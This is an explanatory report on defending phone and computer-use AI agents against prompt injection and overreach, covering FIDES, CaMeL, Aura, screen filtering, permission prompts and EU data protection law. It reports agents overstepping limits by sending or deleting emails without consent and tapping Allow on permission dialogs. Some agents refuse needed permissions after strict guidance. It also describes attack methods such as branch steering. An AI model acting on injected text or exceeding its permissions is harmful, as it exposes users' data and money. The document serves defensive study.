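This rule blocks step 4, because the agent decided to send the message after reading a stranger's text. It also blocks the message the user wanted. Before the agent can tell the guests that dinner has moved to Friday, it has to check whether Friday is free, and the calendar contains the stranger's invitation.

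### Planning without reading strangers' text

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that makes the decisions. The planner receives only a name for the hidden text, such as "calendar entry 1", and can pass the text to a tool under that name without reading it.

If the planner needs information about the contents, it sends a question to a second model that has no tools. For the dinner, the question might be whether Friday evening is free, and the software can force the answer to be yes or no. The hidden text could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction to cancel the dinner. A policy can therefore let the planner act on the answer even though it came from untrusted text.

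With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded, about as many as with Tool Filter.

Agents completed fewer tasks with FIDES and its policies on than without protection. The completion rate fell from 75% to 59% on office tasks, from 70% to 41% on travel, from 99% to 53% on banking and from 93% to 48% on Slack. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which sometimes muddled the names of the hidden items. Replacing it with o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. But many of the banking failures were intended, because in those tasks the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

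The perfect security score also depended on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That is a fair way to test the mechanism, but people labelling fields on a real phone will not know in advance where attackers will hide instructions.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the two models more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a quarantined model without tools processes all outside content. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. If a malicious email changes the address the agent is about to send a file to, this program can trace the address to an untrusted source and refuse to send the file. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks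 in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks.

Later work has tried to make the plans easier to check. CaMeL writes them in a restricted form of the programming language Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises this choice because some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run. Such a rule could require the agent to book a new table before it cancels the old one.

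Both systems were designed for agents that call functions with clear meanings, such as "send email". An agent that works by screen automation issues commands like "click at this point", and the same click could open a menu or pay a bill. It also normally looks at the screen before every step, which CaMeL's planner is not allowed to do.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. A planner writes out the whole task beforehand, with branches for what might appear on the screen, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one or logging in first if the page requires it. A second model then looks at the screen and reports which branch applies. The plans are long, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Because the plan is written beforehand, a hidden instruction can't add steps to it.

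The design reportedly retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected. The protected version completed 62 of them when it had five attempts at each, but only 31 on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is the relevant one for errands such as booking a table, because the agent can't make five bookings and keep the best one. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an unprotected one. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it consulted the planner again at every step.

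An attacker can still choose among the steps already in the plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent clicked to close it and landed on the attacker's website. Attacks got past both defences they tried, which were checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion. An attack like this would probably make the dinner agent book the wrong restaurant, which is bad but much less harmful than letting the attacker give it any order.

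### Building the checks into the operating system

FIDES and CaMeL are programs wrapped around a model. Some researchers want the phone itself to do the checking, partly because today's agents are easily fooled about which app or site they are using. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Doubao to open WeChat and Gmail on a phone that had fake versions of both, and it opened the fakes. When they asked it to check a recent email, it followed a phishing link. When the link failed to open in the email app, Doubao copied the address into a browser and continued.

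Their alternative, Aura, has a central System Agent that interprets the user's request and divides up the work but does not operate the apps. Each app has its own agent, which runs in a sandbox and can act only there. Every message between them passes through a privileged part of the system, the Agent Kernel. The kernel checks cryptographic identities, so a fake app could not pass as Gmail just by copying its icon. It also filters incoming content for hostile instructions, marks data that came from outside, compares what the agents are doing with the original plan, intercepts high-impact actions, and keeps a log.

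On MobileSafetyBench, Aura completed 94.3% of low-risk tasks, compared with about 75% for Doubao. Attacks on high-risk tasks succeeded 4.4% of the time against Aura. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 40% for Doubao, while its introduction says over 50%. Aura was also several times faster. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) says the benchmark has 250 tasks on simulated Android phones, including 50 prompt injection scenarios.

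These results are encouraging, but the two systems differ in more than security. Aura's agents exchange structured messages while Doubao reads screens, which may account for much of the gain in speed and accuracy. Aura also needs a cooperating agent in every app, much like WeChat's arrangement with phone makers, and a registry to verify which agents are genuine. Whoever ran the registry would have much of the power that platform owners have now.

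*AgentKernel* (2026) extends this idea by keeping the agent's private key, which proves its identity to others, in a service outside the agent's control. The key never leaves that service, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy it and impersonate the agent from elsewhere.

AOHP, the modified Android from Zhao and colleagues, keeps existing apps and protects the data the agent handles. Before the agent sees a page, the system replaces sensitive values with placeholders. The agent can see that a field contains a payment card number, for example, but the number itself stays in a protected store called the data vault. If the agent needs to pay a deposit, it submits the placeholder, and a trusted component checks the policy, asks the user where necessary and fills in the number. The system also tracks each value as the agent copies or transforms it, and checks again before the value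 leaves.

This design should stop a malicious shopping app that demands the user's bank balance, because the agent would have no balance to type. Zhao and colleagues tested it on one payment app, which they built themselves and whose sensitive fields they marked in advance. AOHP passed all five kinds of check they ran, such as whether a transfer required the user's consent. This shows that the mechanism can work when a developer has labelled everything correctly, but they did not test it against such attacks.

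The performance results are broader, covering 30 tasks with real apps. The same agent achieved an average completion rate of 75.6% on AOHP and 54.4% on standard Android. The 11 tasks it fully completed on both systems took a total of 19 minutes on AOHP and 34 on standard Android. The time savings came from better interfaces for agents, so they don't show how much time the security checks add. They do suggest that a platform owner could introduce such checks as part of a redesign that makes agents faster overall.

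### Filtering the screen

Many agents will keep working from screenshots for years, and a screenshot includes whatever is near the thing the agent needs. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter of the same name, designed to run on the phone, that covers up the rest before the image goes to a model on a server.

CAPED begins by working out what the task requires. If the user wants to send Bob a beach photo, for example, the agent needs Bob's contact entry and that photo. CAPED then identifies the kind of screen, divides it into text, icons and images, and decides about each one separately. It leaves a settings page visible, but in a photo gallery it covers the pictures by default and reveals only those that a small image model recognises as relevant. It also replaces names with placeholders in both the screenshot and the user's request.

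The researchers tested CAPED by planting private facts in 28 tasks and asking another AI model which facts irrelevant to the task it could infer from the screenshots. They gave more weight to serious matters such as health and money. In successful runs, 77% of these facts by weight leaked without protection and 27% leaked with CAPED. The agent completed about as many tasks with CAPED as without it. When only sensitive text was replaced, 75% still leaked, because faces, thumbnails and shopping recommendations also reveal a lot.

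The results were weaker in more realistic conditions. In Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, leakage fell only from 43% to 35%. On a separate benchmark of 116 ordinary Android tasks, the agent's success rate dropped from 66.4% to 55.2%. CAPED added about 2.3 seconds to each step, bringing the total to nearly 11 seconds, plus almost six seconds at the start of each task. The researchers ran it on computers rather than a physical phone, so the delay for users could be quite different. CAPED also treats screens it doesn't recognise as public, which makes the agent's tasks easier to complete but is a poor default for a banking app that isn't on its list.

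CAPED is meant to limit what a curious model provider learns, and its threat model excludes prompt injection and malicious apps. It could hide Clara's email while the agent looked for the restaurant's name. If a malicious app made her email look like part of the task, CAPED might well reveal it.

Wu and colleagues tested a cruder method, in which the source app blocks all screen capture. The attacker's success rate dropped from 98% to zero on HarmonyOS and from 100% to 44% on Android, but on iOS it stayed at 97%. Agents can often get the same content through another channel, and closing every channel would also stop them from doing legitimate work in that app.

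### Keeping the data from the provider

The dinner trace did not include the company that operates the server, which also receives Clara's email if the model runs there. FIDES does not address this disclosure because Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't observe what the model receives. Under a strict reading of the flow rule, the email should never have left the phone, because the agent provider was not one of the email's permitted readers.

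Running the model on the device keeps the screen's contents from going to a cloud provider. Phones can't run the best models, but an agent may not need the best model for every part of the job. In the design by Foerster and colleagues, a small model on the user's own machine reads the screen, while the planner can run in the cloud because it doesn't receive the screen's contents. The system solved 65% of 60 tasks within five attempts when a small open model read the screen, and 68% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The cloud planner would still receive the request itself, which can include sensitive details, as in "move dinner so Clara can come after chemotherapy". CAPED avoids this by interpreting the request locally as well.

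Attested cloud processing handles work too demanding for the device. Before sending any data, the device requires cryptographic proof of which software the server is running, and it continues only if that software matches a version that outside experts can inspect. If they have confirmed that this version keeps no data, the user no longer has to rely only on the company's promise. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works this way. The guarantee covers only participating servers and depends on the reliability of both the hardware that produces the proof and the experts' inspection.

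Neither method affects what the agent does with its access. A hidden instruction works just as well on a model running on the user's device, and an agent that processes Clara's diagnosis privately can still email it to a stranger.

### Training the model to resist

Model developers also train their models to ignore instructions that don't come from the user. Unlike the other controls, this requires nothing from app developers or platform owners, and it adds no extra step while the agent works. Training can also address problems unrelated to data flows. For example, a data-flow rule wouldn't block a €90 payment for a prepaid menu, because the money goes to a legitimate restaurant and the payment reveals no secrets. A well-trained agent might realise that the user would want to know before it pays.

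Safety training may help phone agents resist attacks, but it is far from sufficient. In tests by Wu and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 82% of runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99% with DeepSeek-V4. The researchers suggest that Gemini's lower rate may reflect stronger safety training.

Telling the model to be careful has similar limits. When Wu and colleagues added to the user's request a sentence forbidding the agent to grant permissions or fetch personal data from other apps, the attacker's success rate fell from 94% to 50%. Putting general security principles in the agent's standing instructions instead lowered the rate only to 93%. The explicit sentence also rules out much legitimate work, since moving the dinner requires the agent to take the guests' details from one app and use them in another.

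Even if developers improve these rates with each new model, an attacker can keep trying until something works. That is the main reason to combine training with FIDES or CaMeL, whose checks don't depend on the model recognising the attack.

### Who writes the policy and who enforces it

All the controls that restrict data or actions need someone to decide what is allowed. On the user's phone, that person must decide whether a restaurant may have the user's mobile number, whether Ben may see Clara's reply and whether accepting an invitation counts as a consequential action. A strict policy makes the agent fail at ordinary errands, as FIDES did in the banking tasks, while a loose one lets the stranger cancel the dinner.

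App developers know best what their data means, and AOHP lets them mark sensitive fields. But a shop that dislikes price comparison could mark its prices as sensitive. The platform owner could set defaults for everyone, but that would give it another way to favour its own agent. When nobody has settled a case, the user usually gets an approval prompt. Clara has the most to lose if her email leaks, but none of these arrangements gives her a say beyond the default that only a message's sender and recipients may read it.

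The policy also needs to be enforced by software that the agent can't bypass. *Ring-0 by Default* applies an old standard from computer security, under which the component that enforces the rules must be impossible to bypass, protected from tampering and simple enough to verify. Rules written in a model's prompt meet none of these conditions. Wu and colleagues want a trusted layer that checks the source, recipient and contents of each transfer between apps, including data that the agent passes on without reading.

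On a phone, that layer has to sit beneath both the agent and the apps, so the platform owner has to build it or let someone else build it. Zhao and colleagues could change Android because its source code is open, but they couldn't have done the same to iOS. Even on Android, an outside agent can't reliably tell a real system dialog from an imitation. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* points out that the interface it would need to do so does not exist.

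The start-up behind the dinner agent could build something like FIDES into its own software to protect its users from the stranger's invitation, without waiting for Google or Apple. These checks would not protect users from the start-up itself, which could remove them in its next update.

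## Does asking the user for permission work?

Platform gatekeeping, legal rules and technical controls all leave some decisions to the user. macOS asks for several confirmations before it gives an agent access to the whole disk, and Android shows a dialog before an assistant starts operating other apps. The EU's Android decision relies on user consent and lets users waive certification. AOHP, the modified Android, asks for the user's approval before some sensitive actions. If people approve these requests without understanding them, all three kinds of safeguard are weaker than they appear.

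### What the user knows when agreeing

A user can give an agent standing permission, permission for one task, or permission for a single action.

Connecting an email account or turning on Full Disk Access gives an agent standing permission. The user knows who offers the agent and roughly what data it can reach, but not what it will do with that access or which strangers will later send it emails. For example, users can let Claude send and forward Gmail messages without approving each one, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026).

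Someone who tells an agent to move dinner to Friday gives permission for a task without knowing the steps, because the agent works those out as it goes. They don't yet know that the restaurant is full on Friday, so they can't have considered whether to pay a deposit somewhere else.

Confirming a single action is the most specific kind of permission, but the prompt may leave out the history that makes the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that the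 file contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

### What counts as a yes

Agents also must work out what the user has agreed to. In the Nature case that Bologa cites, ChatGPT apparently took a researcher's "continue" as permission to send emails. "Continue" might mean "keep drafting" or "do everything you just proposed", and a careful human assistant would have checked before sending the emails. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. In September 2026, another user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026).

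Software that supervises agents can make the same mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the model let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent.

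An agent may lose even a clear instruction to ask for permission. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" on her inbox, but it began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. TechBriefly (2026) explains that the software had lost her instruction when it summarised the older part of the conversation to save space. The agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time it acknowledged its error. Software outside the model should therefore enforce confirmation rules, so that summarising the conversation can't erase them.

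### When the agent answers the dialog

Some permission requests never reach the user, because an agent that operates a phone's screen can itself tap Allow in a permission dialog. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) measured how often agents do this when the task doesn't need the permission.

The researchers ran GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL and a Doubao model in the same agent framework. They used 67 tasks in five Android apps: Calendar, Contacts, Clock, Zoom and the music player PiMusic. At the third step of each task, an imitation Android dialog appeared. Each model did every task four times, with a different request each time, for a total of 1,072 trials.

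None of the four requests involved an attacker. One supported the task. For example, the clock asked to send notifications so that an alarm could go off. The other three ranged from a minor convenience to sensitive access for an optional feature, such as the clock asking to use the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. The agent should have refused these three or left them to the user.

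The researchers also tried two additions to the agent's instructions. One was a short reminder to consider whether the task required the permission. The other was a four-step check that had the agent identify the task and the permission, then refuse anything that wasn't strictly necessary. The table shows how often agents granted access that the task needed and access that it didn't.

| Model | No guidance: needed / unneeded | Short reminder: needed / unneeded | Four-step check: needed / unneeded |
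|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% / 69.2% | 94.0% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 0.0% |
| Qwen | 95.5% / 56.1% | 92.6% / 18.2% | 52.9% / 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74.2% / 26.8% | 68.2% / 15.7% | 27.9% / 0.5% |
| GPT | 67.6% / 25.6% | 34.9% / 2.6% | 16.2% / 0.0% |

The short reminder worked fairly well for Gemini and Qwen. The four-step check almost eliminated unneeded grants, but it also led agents to refuse most of the permissions they needed. For example, an agent that refuses to let the clock app send notifications may set an alarm that never goes off.

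The agents' decisions also depended heavily on what they were doing. In one experiment, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense. Agents agreed in 6 of 41 trials while working in the music app, but in 43 of 56 while working in the calendar. They seem to have treated the request as part of the calendar task. A malicious app could benefit from the same tendency if a user sent an agent into it.

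The study covered few apps, and its models are no longer the newest. Three experts checked which permissions each task needed, but a real user might have wanted an extra feature, such as stopping alarms by voice. Still, Wu and colleagues found in November that newer models also tapped Allow for malicious apps.

A permission dialog protects the user by giving the decision to someone other than the software. If the agent answers the dialog, the model trying to finish the task also decides whether to remove a restriction on that task. Anyone who has taken over the agent can answer it too, and in both cases the phone treats the answer as the user's consent.

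Telling the agent to consult the user when in doubt is not enough, because the agent has to recognise that it is in doubt and then ask. *SEAM* (2026) reports experiments in which agents often opened a page showing that an action would harm someone, then went ahead without telling the user.

The operating system handles every simulated tap, so it could reject simulated taps on its own permission dialogs and wait for the user to touch the screen. A separate model could also decide which permissions to grant. In the August study, using a model that only checked permissions on a small set of calendar tasks cut unneeded grants from 16 of 32 to none, but it also cut needed grants from 30 of 32 to 4.

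Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code is much less obstructive: it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a test on Anthropic employees' work. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. The two results aren't directly comparable because one concerns phone permissions and the other programming.

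### How carefully people decide

People often approve harmful requests too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. This doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline researchers call approval fatigue.

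Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default. The testers also had no projects at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the gap is so large that greater care probably would not close it.

Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py doesn't show what the code inside it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadline pressure, so providers shouldn't assume it shows growing trust.

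Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions or posting publicly that they were travelling.

People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven actions that went too far. In another group, a model handled routine actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group allowed 46% of the seven, so asking fewer questions did not make people stricter. The session took about 11 minutes, so fatigue probably does not explain these approvals.

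A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. That figure is high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. But this group also blocked fewer such actions overall, about 40% compared with 60% among people who decided on each action individually.

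Some of these actions may have been welcome. Of the 34 people who approved every action individually, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 also let it read private messages that the task didn't require. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a provider can't cite customer satisfaction as evidence that its prompts work.

### Better questions and firmer limits

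Providers can ask for confirmation only before actions that could have serious consequences or are hard to undo. For its browser agent o3 Operator, OpenAI required confirmation before a transaction, made users watch while the agent worked on sensitive sites such as email, and had the agent refuse the riskiest tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach, and also recommends letting users preview the plan and interrupt the agent.

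In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

A prompt can also explain an action more clearly. Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs and asked them to decide whether to approve harmless and harmful requests. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 33%. The fourth design used the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in plain words, and people approved 24%. The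 difference between the last two designs could be due to chance.

For the dinner, such a prompt might read: "This tells all four guests that dinner is off. The agent decided to send it after reading a stranger's invitation." With the best design, people took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description, and approved slightly fewer harmless requests (86% instead of 92%). Half a minute is a reasonable delay before paying a deposit, but it is far too long before every tap.

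Showing users a whole plan may hold their attention better than asking them to approve each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is only indirect evidence about safety, since people may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

Spending limits work even when nobody is watching the agent. A €50 limit would stop it from paying €450 for five prepaid menus, whether it had misunderstood the user or followed a hidden instruction. There should also be a weekly limit, or an attacker could take €49 repeatedly. A bank or payment service should enforce both limits, since a dishonest agent provider could ignore its own. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested spending limits, so the case for them rests on how they work rather than on measured results.

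Undo is useful for actions that can be reversed. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. A messaging app could also hold an agent's messages for a few minutes before sending them. But users can only undo mistakes they notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors. They readily spotted errors that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that passed the available checks, and remained confident in their judgement. Similarly, a user could easily miss that an agent had booked the wrong branch of a restaurant if the confirmation email looked normal.

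Permissions that expire limit the damage from a careless approval. If the clock's microphone access ended with the task, the agent's mistake would matter much less. The email service or operating system has to cut off access at the deadline, rather than leaving that to the agent's provider. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) reports that testers of an assistant called Instinct found it kept reading their inboxes after they had revoked its access.

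### If users don't decide, companies will

People approve many harmful actions when asked, but if an agent stops asking them, someone else has to decide what to allow. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic writes the default rules for what to block, although users can change some of them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that offered little transparency or control.

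A company's decisions may be more consistent than a tired user's, but they may also serve the company's interests, for example when a booking earns it commission. The people in Yan's study mostly chose "ask", which suggests that they wanted to decide for themselves, even though they didn't always decide well.

The EU's certification bypass raises the same problem. Without it, Google and the certifiers it approves would decide which agents could use the restricted features. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote Ashwini Rao, head of the security company Eydle, who argues that agents make consent fatigue far worse because their tasks involve so many steps. That is a good argument against constant prompts during a task, but a user makes the bypass decision only once for each service. The greater danger is a caller who persuades the user to approve a fake "security assistant", because the victim can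 read the warning carefully and still believe the caller.

The evidence on fatigue is therefore a weak reason to abolish the bypass. A better response would keep the choice but limit the damage if the user has been deceived. The warning could state plainly that the app will be able to operate the user's banking app. Uncertified agents could also have a low spending limit for their first few weeks, in addition to the one-day wait. The limit would reduce how much money a scam victim could lose, with little disadvantage to people who had built their own agents.

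Whichever agent the user chooses, Bologa points out, a click on "allow" doesn't release its provider from its duties under data protection law.

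## What do privacy, security and AI laws require of these agents?

No EU law deals specifically with AI agents. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* explains that they fall under several overlapping general laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that an agent provider can owe duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) at the same time. The GDPR currently gives the people in the dinner example the most protection, because it already applies in full and covers anyone whose data a company handles, including people who have never been its customers.

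### Who is responsible for the data

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data for a controller and has to follow its instructions. A company can be a processor for one use of the data and a controller for another.

The roles are easiest to assign when the agent is used for work. Suppose the four dinner guests are clients and the user's employer supplies the agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), suggests working out what role each company would have without the agent, then looking for any extra use of data that the agent introduces.

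By that method the employer is the controller, because it chose the agent as its means of doing the job. The agent provider is a processor, and so is the model developer if it receives the emails only to carry out the task. The restaurant is a separate controller, as it would be if an employee had phoned to book. If the agent provider also trains its models on the clients' emails, it does so for its own purpose and needs its own legal justification.

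The Spanish guidelines do not cover agents that people use at home. The GDPR's household exemption, Article 2(2)(c), exempts individuals who use personal data for a purely personal or household activity, which almost certainly includes moving a dinner with friends.

The household exemption does not cover the companies involved. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. A provider that decides which screenshots to upload, how long to keep them and whether its staff may look at them is making a controller's decisions. Google does this when it has reviewers examine Gemini's screenshots to improve its services. A start-up that deletes everything when the task ends has a better argument that it only follows the user's instructions. A platform owner that supplies the operating system but receives none of the data is probably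 neither a controller nor a processor.

Users can lose the exemption. The EU's Court of Justice denied it in 2003 to a woman who had written about her colleagues on a public website, and in 2014 to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Regulators are now considering how it applies to smart glasses. Under preliminary guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, a wearer's responsibility depends on how they use the glasses, such as sharing a recording on a public social media account, according to Europrivacy. Hamburg's regulator concluded in September 2026 that wearers as well as Meta are legally responsible for getting bystanders' permission, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*.

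Using an agent to read messages from friends is closer to private correspondence than filming strangers with smart glasses is, so the GDPR's exemption for personal or household activity should cover it. The exemption would not cover a freelance accountant whose agent searches an inbox for clients' tax records. Many people keep both kinds of message on one phone, and an agent has no reliable way to tell which messages bring its user under the GDPR.

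### How much of the screen may the agent read?

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for a specific, stated purpose and may not reuse it in ways that conflict with that purpose. Under the principle of data minimisation, that purpose also limits how much data the company may collect.

General-purpose agents make both principles harder to follow. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces a British version of the GDPR with the same principles. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that organisations may define their purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. They should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. A regulator could check an agent's use of data against a purpose such as "moving Thursday's dinner to Friday", but "helping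 the user with daily life" would permit almost anything.

Screen reading makes data minimisation harder, because an agent that can view the screen has access to the same data as the user. The AEPD treats screen access as an indirect way of granting the agent privileges. Its guidelines illustrate minimisation with an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list and see everyone's name, or ask the organiser about that one employee. Using a screenshot instead of a structured integration is like downloading the whole list instead of asking the organiser.

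A provider can defend screenshots as necessary when an app exposes no suitable function. Unfiltered screenshots would be harder to defend, because tests of CAPED, the screen filter, suggest that agents often don't need the content it hides. But agents using CAPED succeeded less often on ordinary Android tasks, so a provider could argue that some of that content is necessary. No authority has said how large a loss of performance would justify reading more of the screen.

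Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to open up access gradually as an agent proved reliable, while others wanted agents to have plenty of context from the start to make them more useful and personal. The ICO accepts that an agent with too little data can't do much, but it still expects developers to build tools that control access, which it compares to least privilege.

The GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, distinguishes an agent's context, which disappears when a task ends, from its memory, which carries over to later tasks. Someone who deletes a sensitive file from a folder they share with an agent may not be able to tell whether the file's contents remain in the agent's memory. CIANum suggests separate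 memories for separate uses, with entries that expire automatically.

### When does the user's consent count?

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a provider often won't need it for the user's own information. If the user has signed up for an agent that manages their diary, the provider can usually rely on that contract to read their calendar. It is more likely to need consent for uses beyond that service, such as training a model on the calendar.

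Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. A permission dialog in the operating system rarely meets this standard alone. It may show that an agent is requesting access to the user's photos, but not that the provider will keep them for a year. If an agent won't reschedule a dinner unless the user also agrees to training on their data, that consent probably isn't freely given, because rescheduling the dinner doesn't require the training.

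The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law, also requires a company to get consent before reading information stored on someone's phone or computer, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Looking up Friday evening in the calendar to carry out a request fits that exception. Indexing ten years of email in case some of it proves useful would be much harder to defend.

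An agent that taps "Allow" by itself also creates a legal problem. The AEPD warns that an agent could consent to data use or enter contracts on the user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack. It says organisations should not let agents do this without some control. A company would be unwise to treat such a tap as the user's unambiguous agreement.

Careless human approval can also be legally inadequate. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Choosing a restaurant is too minor to count, but letting an agent pick a landlord's tenant from 40 emails would count. CIANum cites a 2023 Court of Justice ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, for the principle that human involvement must be real and influence the outcome. A landlord who clicks "approve" without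 reading the applications would not meet that test, and the high approval rates in Anthropic's data suggest this will be a common problem.

### Clara's message

The user can't consent for Clara, the guest who is having chemotherapy, and she has no contract with the start-up. The start-up could claim a legitimate interest in reading an ordinary reply such as "Friday works". The GDPR allows this if Clara's interests don't outweigh the start-up's. People who write to a friend about dinner can reasonably expect the friend to use some software to keep track of replies.

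Health information has stronger protection. A legitimate interest is not enough, and a company normally needs the person's explicit consent or another of the exceptions listed in Article 9. The Court of Justice made this stricter in a 2023 case about Meta. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A screenshot of Clara's conversation closely fits that description. Wanting only to know who was coming on Friday would not exempt the start-up.

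Taken literally, this reasoning would create legal problems for many ordinary services, since every email company stores messages about people's illnesses. An agent provider could argue that it acts only as the user's tool and should be treated like an email company. That argument has some merit if the provider uses the message only to finish the errand, although Clara chose to use the messaging service but not the agent. It is much weaker once the provider keeps the message, shows it to reviewers or adds it to a memory. A model that runs on the phone avoids most of the problem because the provider never receives the message.

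Clara also has a right to know who holds her data. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people don't realise an organisation is using their information. A company that gets personal data from someone else must normally inform the person within a reasonable period, which the EU's GDPR caps at a month. The GDPR makes an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and a provider would surely rely on it. Otherwise, the provider might have to write to everyone who has ever emailed its users, and collect more data about them to do so.

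Clara can ask to access her data or have it deleted, but she has to know whom to ask. CIANum points out that a person may not know which agent collected the information, where it went and which company is responsible. It recommends keeping a record of each task that shows what personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, and in what order. This record would help the start-up answer Clara, but it would also contain private information and need a deletion date.

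If a hidden instruction made the agent send Clara's message to a stranger, that would be a data breach under the GDPR. A controller has to report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to Clara is high, the controller has to tell her as well.

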